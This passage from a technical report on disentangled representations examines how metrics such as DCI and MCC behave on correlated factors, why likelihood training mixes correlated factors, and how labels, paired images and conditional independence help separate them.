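Completeness is the same calculation done for each factor, and is 1 if a single dimension is enough to predict that factor. Informativeness is the prediction error.

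The code (s₁, s₂) has a disentanglement and a completeness of 1. In the code (u, v), u has an importance of 0.95 for both factors, and v has an importance of 0.32 for both. Each dimension matters equally for foot length and height, so disentanglement is 0. Completeness is 0.19, because three quarters of the importance for each factor falls on u. The prediction error is zero for both codes.

The result also depends on the regression model. When Eastwood and Williams applied DCI to a VAE trained on pictures of teapots, the disentanglement score was 0.67 with a linear model and 0.86 with a random forest. The weighting in the third step can also hide missing factors. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with independent factors and enough data, a code that represents some factors perfectly and omits the rest still scores 1 for both disentanglement and completeness, and the omission shows only in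 the prediction error.

Suter and colleagues also turned the causal definition into a score, based on how far a dimension can move in the worst case when its own factor stays fixed and the others change. When they compared five models on dSprites, this score and a DCI-style score disagreed about two of them. β-TCVAE ranked first on the causal score and last on the DCI-style score, while DIP-VAE ranked fourth on the causal score and first on the DCI-style score. The other three models ranked the same or nearly the same on both. One DIP-VAE dimension closely followed an object's size and was in the top 18% of all dimensions on the DCI-style score. It was in the bottom 4% on the causal score because changes in position or rotation could also move it a lot. A worst-case score detects such effects even when they are too irregular to help a regression model.

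The average disentanglement score can be high even when the pair of factors that matters is entangled. Suppose a six-dimensional code for Shapes3D gives four of the six factors a dimension each, but mixes the other two equally in both remaining dimensions. Each mixed dimension scores 1 − log₆ 2 = 0.61, so the average over all six dimensions is 0.87. If the score were calculated using only the two mixed factors and their dimensions, it would be 0.

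Träuble and colleagues observed this in practice. They correlated two factors in the training data and found no clear relationship between the strength of the correlation and any of the standard scores. When they recalculated the scores for the two correlated factors alone, only DCI clearly tracked the entanglement. The BetaVAE metric could not have done so, because any linear mixture of the factors would get a perfect score.

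They therefore used a pairwise entanglement score. To compute it, they treated factors and dimensions as points in a network, weighted the links by importance, and removed all links below a threshold. The score is the highest threshold at which the two factors are still connected through shared dimensions. With the linear weights from the example, scaled to sum to 1 for each factor, foot length and height stay connected through u up to a threshold of 0.75. In the code (s₁, s₂), they are never connected.

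When object size and orientation were most strongly correlated in Shapes3D, their average pairwise score was 0.38, compared with 0.08 when they were uncorrelated. The median for the other pairs was 0.09. The effect was much smaller in the other two datasets, where the correlated pair's score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 on dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 on MPI3D.

### Measuring on correlated data

Testing a code on correlated factors can make it look more or less entangled than it is. Funke and colleagues analysed two factors with a correlation of 0.8, each observed with some noise. The best linear estimate of the first factor gave a weight of 0.81 to that factor's own observation and 0.14 to the other, because the other observation helps to compensate for the noise. If the two noisy observations are the code, each dimension responds to only one factor, but the code's DCI disentanglement is only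 0.40 with these weights as importances. On uncorrelated factors, the second weight would be zero and the same code would score 1.

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, can err in the other direction. It pairs each factor with a different dimension and averages the absolute correlations within the pairs. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on recovering the factors behind data and found that 25 used MCC and only two used DCI. For the entangled code (s₁ + ½s₂, ½s₁ + s₂), MCC rises from 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated to 0.98 when their correlation is 0.8, although the code is unchanged. Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC approaches 1 for entangled linear codes as the correlation approaches 1, but this doesn't hold for every such code. If the two dimensions are the sum and difference of the factors, MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.63 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, because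 the difference becomes less strongly correlated with both factors.

MCC can even be high for a code that contains no information about the factors. In one of Joshi and colleagues' tests, with half as many dimensions as samples, random numbers scored 0.83. For correlated factors they recommend R², the share of each factor's variance that a regression recovers from the whole code. But R² is 1 for both (s₁, s₂) and (u, v), so it doesn't measure whether each factor has its own dimension.

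Another solution is to train on correlated data and compute the scores on uncorrelated data. Funke and colleagues did this, as did *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026). In the 2026 paper's experiments, methods that forced the parts of the code to be independent achieved low mutual information but lost information about the factors, so low dependence alone was a poor sign of success.

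An uncorrelated test set may not be available for natural photographs. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) examines models that predict named attributes such as "bald" and "beard". It uses a score that compares the relations between the learned attributes with those between the true ones, and so penalises a model only for relations that the data do not contain.

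Funke and colleagues prefer to measure prediction error under a correlation shift. A linear readout predicts each factor from its own block of dimensions. In their example with two noisy observations, ordinary regression explained 91.9% of the variance at the training correlation of 0.8 and 87.6% with uncorrelated factors. Forcing the two dimensions to be independent reduced these figures to 69.8% and 65.0%. The shift to uncorrelated factors lowered performance by about the same amount with either method, so the level of performance matters as well as the change.

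The same measure works on photographs. When Funke and colleagues made "male" and "smiling" correlated in CelebA, an ordinary classifier failed to recognise 49% of the rare non-smiling men. Such errors matter in practice, but they can also have causes other than mixing, such as too few examples of a combination. They also cannot be used to test the third premise, that mixed codes cause failures on new combinations. If failure under a shift is the measure of entanglement, the premise is true by definition, so a test needs a separate measure of how the code responds to each factor.

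## Why likelihood training mixes correlated factors

Training a VAE raises a lower bound on the likelihood of the training images. Träuble and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that a disentangled model cannot reach the highest possible likelihood if the factors behind those images are correlated. This is the most direct argument for the second premise, that training on confounded data favours a representation that mixes the factors.

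### The proposition and its assumptions

The proposition compares the distribution of the true factors, p*(c), with the prior over codes, p(z). It makes three assumptions:

1. The prior is fixed and its dimensions are independent, as in the standard Gaussian prior of a VAE.
2. The true factors are dependent in the training data.
3. Some smooth map with a smooth inverse turns the distribution of the factors into the prior.

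Under these assumptions, a model can match the distribution of the training images only if its code is entangled.

Suppose that the code is disentangled, so that each latent dimension depends on one factor. To generate an image, the model draws from a prior whose dimensions are independent and converts each dimension back into its own factor, so the factors are also independent. The model therefore generates too many tall people with small feet, and its distribution differs from that of the training images. An entangled model can avoid this because, under the third assumption, a map exists that turns the prior's independent dimensions into factors with the right dependence. This map cannot treat each factor separately.

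The proof also needs two conditions. The model must turn factors into images exactly as the real process does, so that only its distribution of factors can be wrong. Each image must also determine its factors. If every photograph cut people off at the ankle, foot length would not affect the images, and a model with the wrong relation between foot length and height could still match them perfectly.

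The proposition implies that a model must mix the factors to fit perfectly, but an entangled model can still fit poorly if it mixes them in the wrong way.

### Two correlated Gaussian factors

The linear case needs only a few lines of algebra. Let c contain foot length s₁ and height s₂, both with variance 1, and let C be their covariance matrix, with the correlation of 0.8 off the diagonal. A linear code is z = Mc for some invertible matrix M, and its covariance is MCMᵀ. To match the standard Gaussian prior, the code must satisfy

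MCMᵀ = I, and therefore MᵀM = C⁻¹.

Here C⁻¹ has 2.78 on the diagonal and −2.22 off it. If M were diagonal, or a diagonal matrix with its rows reordered, MᵀM would be diagonal and could not equal C⁻¹, so M must mix the factors. The same holds for any number of correlated factors, because C⁻¹ is diagonal only if C is.

Many matrices solve this equation, since rotating a code that matches the prior gives another one that does. Three of the solutions are:

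| Code | One dimension | Other dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Sum and difference | 0.53s₁ + 0.53s₂ | 1.58s₁ − 1.58s₂ |
| Symmetric | 1.49s₁ − 0.75s₂ | 1.49s₂ − 0.75s₁ |
| Remainder | s₁ | 1.67s₂ − 1.33s₁ |

All three reach the same likelihood. The remainder code keeps one dimension for foot length alone, and its other dimension gives height relative to the height predicted from foot length. The proposition therefore rules out a fully disentangled code, but it doesn't require every dimension to be mixed.

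### What a disentangled model loses

The proof also gives the size of the loss. The average log-likelihood falls short of its maximum by the divergence between the true distribution of images and the model's. Under the conditions above, this equals the divergence between the two distributions of factors. A disentangled model generates independent factors, with some distribution qᵢ for each, so its shortfall is

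KL(p* ‖ ∏ qᵢ) = KL(p* ‖ ∏ p*ᵢ) + Σ KL(p*ᵢ ‖ qᵢ),

where p*ᵢ is the true distribution of factor i on its own. The sum on the right disappears if the model gets each separate distribution right. The other term remains, and for two factors it is their mutual information.

For foot length and height, the loss is 0.51 nats per image, so the best entangled model gives a typical training image about 1.67 times as much probability density as the best disentangled one. With a correlation of 0.5 the loss would be 0.14 nats, and with 0.95 it would be 1.16. Collecting more images doesn't reduce the loss per image.

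The grid from the beginning of the report is a simpler example of the same result. If a generator picks colour and shape independently, half of its pictures are red squares and blue circles, which never occur in training. It therefore gives red circles and blue squares only half the probability they have in the training data, which raises the loss by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit, per picture.

### A tie with independent factors

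In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove an earlier and better-known result about independent factors. For any such factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps mix every factor into every dimension and leave the distribution of the code unchanged. If foot length and height were independent standard Gaussians, for example, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 would be too. A model with the mixed code could then generate exactly the same images as one with the disentangled code, so nobody could tell from unlabelled images, however many, which code was right. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement without labels is impossible unless the model and the data have further helpful structure.

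With independent factors, then, the likelihood is indifferent between disentangled codes and many entangled ones. With correlated factors and an independent prior, it favours entangled codes. Whether a tie or a loss results depends on the prior as well as the data:

| Factors | Prior | Best disentangled code |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | Ties with many entangled codes |
| Correlated | Fixed and independent | Loses the factors' mutual information |
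| Correlated | Able to learn the correlation | Ties with many entangled codes |

### A prior that allows correlation

If the prior can have a correlation of 0.8, the code (s₁, s₂) fits the data perfectly and the loss disappears. But likelihood then gives no reason to prefer that code, because transforming it by any invertible matrix M gives an equally good fit if the prior's covariance can adjust to MCMᵀ. Even if the prior were fixed at the correct covariance C, infinitely many mixed codes would have the same distribution.

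Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) make the same point about nonlinear models in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. If the prior is flexible enough, a decoder that copies its input can fit any data without identifying any factor. They prove that two further conditions make the solution unique, up to the order and scaling of the dimensions. First, the factors must change the image in perpendicular directions, with an additional restriction on how these directions vary together. Second, every combination of factor values within a bounded range must be possible, though the factors may still be strongly dependent.

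To test this, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows, which are generative models built from invertible networks, on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Flows trained without the requirement of perpendicular effects fitted the data but did not recover the factors. Adding the requirement often brought recovery close to perfect, and the flows did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. However, the data were designed to meet the theorem's conditions. Data with missing combinations would not meet them, and neither would the Gaussian example. In that example, foot length and height have no upper or lower limit, so every combination of values is possible in the sum-and-difference code as well as in the disentangled one.

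*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) also defines factors by how they act on the data rather than by how often they occur together. It gives conditions under which groups of latent dimensions are identifiable even if the factors are dependent. Both results suggest that dependent factors can be separated, but that something other than the likelihood has to identify them.

### Discrete factors

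The proposition does not strictly apply to the grid, because no smooth invertible map turns two colours and two shapes into a Gaussian code. The loss calculation still applies, since it depends only on probabilities. Entangled codes can avoid the loss in the discrete case too.

The non-uniform grid has 45% red circles, 5% red squares, 5% blue circles and 45% blue squares. A decoder with two independent Gaussian inputs, z₁ and z₂, can match these frequencies. It draws a red object if z₁ is negative and a blue one if z₁ is positive. It draws a red object as a circle if z₂ is below its 90th percentile, a blue object as a circle if z₂ is below its 10th percentile, and a square otherwise. But when z₂ is 0, moving z₁ from negative to positive turns a red circle into a blue square. A decoder that used one input for colour and the other for shape would lose 0.37 nats of log-likelihood per picture.

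Some discrete structure can be recovered even when the factors aren't independent. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) considers continuous factors whose probability density jumps at certain values. As *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) explains, these jumps form a grid aligned with the factors, and they remain when a smooth invertible map turns the factors into observations. A code whose jumps line up with its axes recovers the cells of the grid, up to the order and direction of the axes. The method has to look for these jumps because a high likelihood alone doesn't guarantee that they line up with the axes.

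### Imperfect training

The proposition is about the highest possible likelihood, but VAEs maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood. For each image, the gap between the log-likelihood and the bound is KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)), the error in the encoder's estimate of which codes could have produced the image. A disentangled code could achieve a higher bound than an entangled one if its gap were smaller by more than the factors' mutual information. This is more plausible when the correlation is weak. At a correlation of 0.2, a difference of about 0.02 nats would be enough.

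Training may also stop at a code that isn't the best. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on data with independent factors and found that random seeds and settings such as penalty strength mattered more than the choice of method. They also found that stronger penalties for dependence generally made random samples from the encoder less dependent but made the means, which usually serve as the code, more dependent. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly.

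### Why one dimension follows the correlation and the other crosses it

The likelihood does not favour any of the three mixed codes in the table above. In the experiments with strong correlations, however, Träuble and colleagues typically found a version of the sum-and-difference code. One latent dimension ran along the line of correlation, so both factors changed together in the usual way, and another ran at right angles to it.

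The noise in the encoder explains this preference. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018), Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius point out that rotating the code, and letting the decoder undo the rotation, leaves the likelihood unchanged. But a standard VAE adds independent noise to each dimension, and rotating the code changes how this noise affects the picture. The result is a preference for dimensions that change the picture in perpendicular directions:

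1. Let Jⱼ be the change in the picture when dimension j increases by one unit. If the noise is small, it adds an average squared error of Σ σⱼ²|Jⱼ|² to the reconstruction.
2. For dimensions with little noise, the KL term depends on the noise almost entirely through −Σ ln σⱼ. This fixes the product of the σⱼ for a given KL cost. With d dimensions in use, the smallest possible error is then d(∏ σⱼ|Jⱼ|)^(2/d), which occurs when the noise in every dimension contributes equally.
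3. Rotating the code changes the lengths |Jⱼ| but not the volume that the vectors Jⱼ span. By Hadamard's inequality, the product of the lengths is at least this volume, and equals it only if the vectors are perpendicular.

*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best solution for a linear VAE uses the principal components of the data (the perpendicular directions of greatest variance), provided that their variances differ. If each picture consists of two measurements, foot length and height, the variance is 1.8 in the direction where both increase and 0.2 in the direction where one increases and the other decreases, so the principal components are the sum and difference of the two measurements.

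The same mechanism can separate independent factors. If foot length and height were uncorrelated and affected the picture by different amounts, the principal components would be the factors themselves. When the factors are correlated, the size of their effects determines how the code mixes them. If foot length changed the picture three times as strongly as height, the two dimensions would be 0.93s₁ + 0.09s₂ and 1.66s₂ − 1.38s₁, which is close to the remainder code.

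This analysis also shows when the code shrinks to a single number for "size". The decoder models each picture as its output plus random noise, and a linear VAE with a fixed noise variance keeps only the components whose variance exceeds that of the noise. With a noise variance of 0.1 it keeps both the sum and the difference, but with 0.5 it keeps only the sum. Multiplying the KL term by β has the same effect on the code as multiplying the noise variance by β, so raising β from 1 to 3 would make the model with a noise variance of 0.1 drop the difference too.

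Simon and colleagues tested the role of the encoder's noise in nonlinear models by replacing the independent noise in a β-VAE with a more flexible distribution. The average DCI disentanglement score over ten runs fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. Both data sets had independent factors and the new model kept the β-VAE's independent prior, so such a prior is not enough to separate even independent factors.

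### A study of 4,260 models

To see how much mixing occurs in practice, Träuble and colleagues made five correlated data sets from dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D. In each, they drew the values of two factors with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where α adjusts for the different numbers of values and σ is relative to the range of the factors. A smaller σ keeps the pairs closer to a line and makes the correlation stronger. All other factors were uniform and independent.

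The study used six methods (β-VAE, FactorVAE, AnnealedVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE), each with six settings and five random seeds. This gave 180 models for each combination of data set and correlation strength, or 2,880 in total. Another 1,380 models used pairs of images as a form of supervision. All the models had ten latent dimensions.

The table gives the average pairwise entanglement score for the correlated factors. The typical score for other pairs was between 0.07 and 0.16, depending on the data set.

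| Data set | Correlated factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | object size, orientation (azimuth) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites | rotation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D | two joint angles | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Shapes3D | object colour, size | 0.29 | 0.28 | not tested | not tested |
| Shapes3D | object colour, orientation | 0.25 | 0.23 | not tested | not tested |

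Stronger correlations led to more mixing in every data set. On dSprites, the effect was clearer in a mutual-information version of the score, which rose from 0.14 without correlation to 0.34 at σ = 0.2.

Methods that penalise dependence more directly had the same problem. On Shapes3D with size and orientation uncorrelated, FactorVAE scored 0.03 and β-TCVAE 0.05, compared with 0.08 for β-VAE. At σ = 0.2 the order was reversed, with 0.48 for FactorVAE, 0.41 for β-TCVAE and 0.38 for β-VAE. This is expected from the proposition, because dimensions that each represent one of several correlated factors cannot be independent.

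However, the size of the likelihood loss does not predict the amount of mixing very well. For two continuous factors that range from 0 to 1, the formula above gives a mutual information of 0.43 nats at σ = 0.2, 0.08 at σ = 0.4 and 0.01 at σ = 0.7. From σ = 0.2 to σ = 0.4, the possible loss falls by about four fifths, but the entanglement score on Shapes3D falls by only a third. The preference for principal components may help explain this. When two factors have equally large effects on the picture, any positive correlation makes their sum and difference the principal components, though the preference for them is weak when the correlation is weak.

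The mixing also affected predictions that should not depend on one of the factors. Träuble and colleagues treated one correlated factor as a protected attribute, such as sex, and scored unfairness by how strongly predictions of the other factor depended on it. The score rose as the correlation got stronger.

### Pairs with almost no chance of appearing in training

An entangled model can still reconstruct new combinations of factors. Träuble and colleagues took the Shapes3D model with the highest DCI score among the 180 trained at σ = 0.2. It had separated the uncorrelated factors well, but two of its dimensions mixed size and orientation. The model reconstructed six images whose size and orientation were far from the line of correlation.

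In a plot of the two mixed dimensions, training images of equal size formed lines, as did those of equal orientation. Extending these lines beyond the training data produced a grid, and the codes of the new images fell roughly at the grid positions matching their sizes and orientations. Changing the other dimensions of one of these codes changed the remaining factors as expected.

The sum-and-difference code shows how this is possible. A person whose foot length is 1.5 standard deviations below average and whose height is 1.5 above has u = 0 and v = −4.7. The prior almost never produces such a v, so the model would rarely generate this person on its own. But if the encoder and decoder still behave as they do nearer the training data, the model can encode and reconstruct a photograph of the person. A low probability under the model therefore does not imply a poor reconstruction. The single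 "size" number would not allow this, because it omits the difference between the factors.

The test used only six images and one model, chosen for its high disentanglement score, and the evidence was visual, with no error rate. Träuble and colleagues showed similar plots for four more models, trained on data in which object colour was correlated with size or orientation. These models were also chosen for their scores, so the remaining models might not have done as well.

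The new pairs also had a small chance of appearing in training. With both factors scaled from 0 to 1, the formula makes the most extreme pairs about 4 millionths as likely as a pair on the line. Träuble and colleagues describe this as numerically zero, but it is not the same as removing the combinations from the data. Even so, the result shows that an entangled code does not always prevent a model from handling rare or new combinations. Other studies have found disentangled models that fail on them.

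### Two ways to separate the factors

Because the sum-and-difference code keeps both factors, a few labels can be enough to separate them. Träuble and colleagues used labelled images to find the two dimensions that mattered most for the correlated factors. They then trained a linear regression to predict the factors from these dimensions and replaced the dimensions with the predictions.

With 100 labels, about 0.02% of the number of images in Shapes3D, this reduced the entanglement score for size and orientation from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels reduced the score at σ = 0.2 only slightly further, to 0.15.

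The method works only if two dimensions contain the correlated factors and little else. Linear regression is also poorly suited to colours, which have no natural order, so for these the researchers used a small neural network and 1,000 labelled images in which the factors were independent. This lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and orientation.

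The other repair is to train the model on pairs of images that differ in only one factor, without labels for which factor differs. For each pair, the model treats the code dimensions that differ least as shared and averages the encoder's estimates for them. Changing foot length alone would alter both dimensions of the sum-and-difference code but only one dimension of the disentangled code, so the training objective now favours the disentangled code.

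Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models this way on the three correlated versions of Shapes3D. Many reached a perfect DCI score, even with strong correlations. The pairs did not have to include unusual combinations. When one of the correlated factors changed, its new value still followed the correlation, so the change was typically very small. Another 1,020 models, trained on pairs in which an intervention set the new value, gave similar results.

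These models still had an independent prior, which according to the proposition favours an entangled code, but the extra information from the pairs was evidently strong enough to outweigh this. However, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2020) prove in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* that when some factors cause others, methods with an independent prior fail to disentangle them even with labels. No code can fully satisfy both the labels, which favour separate factors, and the prior, which favours independent dimensions. Shen and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a causal model of the factors and train it together with the rest of the network. This requires labels for some images and advance knowledge of at least the order in which the factors can influence one another.

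### More correlated pairs

Roth and colleagues extended the experiments to more than 20,000 models and to data with several correlated pairs of factors. They trained on correlated images and measured DCI on uncorrelated ones. The table gives β-VAE's median DCI scores, multiplied by 100, with the best settings for each case. The correlated pairs had σ = 0.1, except in the last column, where one factor was correlated with all the others at σ = 0.2.

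| Data set | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| dSprites | 32.2 | 9.5 | 7.5 | not possible | 11.4 |
| MPI3D | 25.6 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 11.6 | 11.8 |

On Shapes3D, one correlated pair did not change the overall score. This agrees with Träuble and colleagues' finding that averages over all factors can hide a single mixed pair. With three correlated pairs, the score fell by almost half. On dSprites, a single pair reduced the score by more than two thirds.

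Even the scores near 40 may not indicate much separation. Joshi and colleagues constructed linear codes that mixed all the factors and had 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors, and these codes scored about 0.42. The β-VAE results are therefore better evidence that disentanglement declined than of how much remained.

Dropping the independence requirement appears to help. The method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* instead rewards codes whose parts can be recombined into valid images. Its DCI score on Shapes3D was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. β-VAE's score fell much more, but each case had only three runs, and the two methods differ in more than their treatment of independence.

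## Labels and the kind of independence to require

A few labels, or pairs of images that differ in one factor, helped VAEs to separate correlated factors. But even labelling every factor in every training image does not fully prevent mixing if the inputs are noisy. Funke and colleagues show this with a linear example in which the model learns from the true values of both factors and still mixes them.

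### Two factors seen through noise

Let s₁ and s₂ again be foot length and height, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.8. The model receives only a noisy measurement of each:

x₁ = s₁ + n₁, x₂ = s₂ + n₂

The errors n₁ and n₂ have a variance of 0.1 and are independent of each other and of the factors. During training, labels give the model the true foot length and height of every person.

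If C is the covariance matrix of the factors, the linear estimate with the smallest squared error multiplies the measurements by C(C + 0.1I)⁻¹. The matrix C + 0.1I has 1.1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, so its determinant is 1.21 − 0.64 = 0.57. The two weights for foot length are

(1 × 1.1 − 0.8 × 0.8)/0.57 = 0.81 for x₁, and (0.8 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.8)/0.57 = 0.14 for x₂.

The weights for height are the same in reverse order. The estimate of foot length therefore depends partly on measured height, although the model had a label for each factor. The estimate explains 91.9% of the variance in foot length at the training correlation, 87.6% when foot length and height are uncorrelated, and 83.3% when their correlation is −0.8.

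Funke and colleagues give the noise variance as 0.01 in their text but give no value in their appendix. Only the ratio of noise variance to factor variance matters here, and their weights and percentages require a ratio of 0.1. With a ratio of 0.01, the model would explain 99.0% of the variance in training and 98.9% without the correlation, so the example would show almost no effect.

### Why the model borrows from the other factor

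This happens because least squares shrinks the measurement along each direction, multiplying it by the fraction of its variance that comes from the factors. In the direction where both factors increase together, the factors have a variance of 1.8 and the noise has a variance of 0.1, so the multiplier is 1.8/1.9 = 0.95. In the perpendicular direction, where one factor increases as the other decreases, the factors have a variance of only 0.2 and the noise is the same, so the multiplier is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67.

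The model thus treats an unusual combination as probably a measurement error. For someone whose feet are 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average and whose height is 1.5 above average, the model estimates foot length at −1.0 on average. The foot measurement alone, with its best weight of 1/1.1 = 0.91, would give an average of −1.36, which is closer to the true value. For someone 1.5 above average in both, the two estimates are 1.42 and 1.36, so borrowing from height helps. Such people are far more common in the training data, which is why borrowing lowers the average error. Training with more labels would only make the estimates of these same weights more precise.

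The amount of noise determines how much the model's performance drops when the correlation disappears. The table gives the percentage of variance explained after training at a correlation of 0.8.

| Noise variance | Least squares, correlation 0.8 | Least squares, no correlation | Own measurement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 91.9% | 87.6% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 59.5% | 36.8% | 50.0% |
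| 10 | 13.9% | 4.2% | 9.1% |

The model gains nothing from using one factor to predict another correlated with it when there is little noise, and it can explain little of the variance in either case when there is a lot. Funke and colleagues likewise found the largest drop at intermediate noise levels and strong training correlations.

### Three requirements for the code

The usual remedy of requiring the two parts of the code to be independent rules out accurate codes when the factors are correlated, as the earlier argument about blocks of dimensions showed. In the linear example, the model makes its two outputs uncorrelated by estimating foot length as 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂. This lowers the estimate for a tall person, whereas least squares used the correlation between height and foot length to raise it.

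The alternative that Funke and colleagues propose is to require independence only when one of the factors is held fixed. They illustrate the idea with countries' Nobel laureates and chocolate consumption per head. The two are correlated, but a country's wealth explains most of the dependence, so little of it remains among equally wealthy countries. Conditional mutual information measures what remains:

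I(z₁; z₂ | s) = average over s of KL(p(z₁, z₂ | s) ‖ p(z₁ | s) p(z₂ | s)).

This must be zero both when s is foot length and when s is height. For example, among people of the same height, the code for foot length should carry no information about the code for height. The codes may still be correlated across the whole population.

The next table compares the three models. Its last two columns give the mutual information between the two outputs, first overall and then with one factor fixed.

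| Requirement | Variance explained at correlation 0.8 | At 0 | At −0.8 | Mutual information | With one factor fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 91.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% | 0.66 nats | 0.10 nats |
| Accuracy and independence | 69.8% | 65.0% | 60.1% | 0 | 0.53 nats |
| Accuracy and conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 0.38 nats | 0 |

The true factors share 0.51 nats of information. The first model's estimates have a correlation of 0.85, which overstates the factors' dependence. The second model removes the overall dependence but creates a new one among people of the same height. The third model loses one percentage point in training and nothing when the correlation changes.

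A short calculation shows why conditional independence, together with the labels, makes each output use only its own measurement. Let z₁ = ax₁ + bx₂ and z₂ = cx₁ + dx₂. When foot length is fixed, x₁ varies only through noise, with variance 0.1, while x₂ has variance 0.46 (0.36 from height and 0.1 from noise). The covariance of the two outputs is therefore 0.1ac + 0.46bd. When height is fixed instead, it is 0.46ac + 0.1bd. Both are zero only if ac = 0 and bd = 0. Three kinds of code meet this condition: the one in which each output uses its own measurement, the same code with the outputs swapped, and codes in which one output is constant. The labels exclude the swapped and constant codes. Conditioning on only one factor would give a single equation, which many mixed codes also satisfy.

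Funke and colleagues report the identity matrix as the third model's weights. Those exact weights would explain 90.0% of the variance, and reaching 90.9% requires multiplying each measurement by 0.91.

They also state that conditional independence recovers the factors when the measurements are mixtures. With equal, independent noise in the measurements, this holds only if the factors affect the measurements in perpendicular directions. Otherwise, undoing the mixture also mixes the noise, so the recovered factors remain dependent when one of them is fixed. Photographs can have the same problem because poor lighting may obscure two attributes at once.

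### Training with shuffled codes

For neural networks there is no formula for the conditional mutual information, so Funke and colleagues reduce it by adversarial training. The encoder gives each attribute its own block of latent dimensions, and a linear classifier predicts each attribute from its block. One training step then works as follows for the attribute "smiling":

1. Select the images in the batch that show smiling people, and take their codes.
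2. Make shuffled codes by joining the "smiling" block from one of these people to the remaining blocks from another.
3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the original codes from the shuffled ones.
4. Train the encoder to make this impossible while keeping the attribute predictions accurate.
5. Repeat for people who are not smiling, and then for each value of every other attribute.

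If shuffling among smiling people makes no detectable difference, their blocks are independent. Shuffling across the whole batch would require overall independence. The conditional version needs discrete attributes, and it takes more computation as the number of attributes and values grows. It can use partly labelled data, because step 1 requires only the label for the attribute in question. The researchers used plain encoders rather than VAEs, whose objective favours overall independence. Gaudi and colleagues impose a related conditional independence on diffusion models.

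The requirement cannot separate factors that always vary together. In the original grid of red circles and blue squares, an encoder could put the same number in both blocks, −1 for a red circle and +1 for a blue square. Both classifiers would be perfectly accurate. Among red objects both blocks would be constant, so shuffling them would change nothing and the conditional mutual information would be zero. Adding red squares to the training set removes this solution, because the colour block must then have the same distribution for red circles and red squares.

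### Occluded digits and smiling faces

Funke and colleagues first tested the method on images of two handwritten digits side by side, each either a 3 or an 8. In training, the two digits usually matched. Grey patches covered parts of the digits, because the original images contain so little noise that ordinary training already did well. Black patches would have blended into the background and could have made an 8 look like a clean 3. When the left digit is unclear, a model can predict it from the right one, just as the linear model used the other measurement. When matching pairs became less common, accuracy fell for the ordinary model and the one with independent blocks, while the model with conditional independence was more robust.

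The second test used CelebA photographs, with no added noise. The researchers selected images so that "male" and "smiling" had a correlation of 0.8, which made smiling men and non-smiling women common. The table gives the share of wrong predictions on images with the same correlation.

| Group | Ordinary classifier | Independent blocks | Conditionally independent blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smiling women (common) | 4% | 24% | 9% |
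| Smiling men (common) | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Smiling women (rare) | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| Non-smiling men (rare) | 49% | 26% | 25% |

The classifier with independent blocks made fewer errors for smiling women than for non-smiling women, although its training data contained far fewer of them. This resembles the negative weight in the linear example. If all four groups were equally common, the average error would be about 23% for the ordinary classifier, 22% with independent blocks and 16% with conditional independence.

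Requiring conditional independence raises the average error when the correlation stays the same. If the two common groups each made up 45% of the images and the two rare groups 5% each, the average error would be about 8% for the ordinary classifier and 10% for the conditional one. So the ordinary classifier is the better choice if the correlation is expected to persist. Funke and colleagues accordingly note that their method relies on knowing beforehand which correlations a model should not use.

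The codes also became less entangled, as measured by DCI disentanglement. For codes with one dimension per attribute, the average score on uncorrelated photographs was 0.46 with ordinary training, 0.60 with independence and 0.81 with conditional independence. All three scored perfectly on the BetaVAE metric. The conditional method still performed best under the shift when the researchers reduced the labels per attribute from 10,260 to as few as 513.

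Even so, a quarter of the predictions for non-smiling men were wrong. In the linear example, the requirement removes the whole effect of the shift, but the photographs included few examples of the rare groups, and adversarial training only approximates the requirement.

### Requiring only that every combination be possible

Conditional independence needs labels, which an unsupervised model does not have. Roth and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement called factorised support. The support of a code is the set of values that occur with non-zero probability. It is factorised if it contains every combination of the values that each dimension takes:

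S(z₁, …, z_k) = S(z₁) × … × S(z_k).

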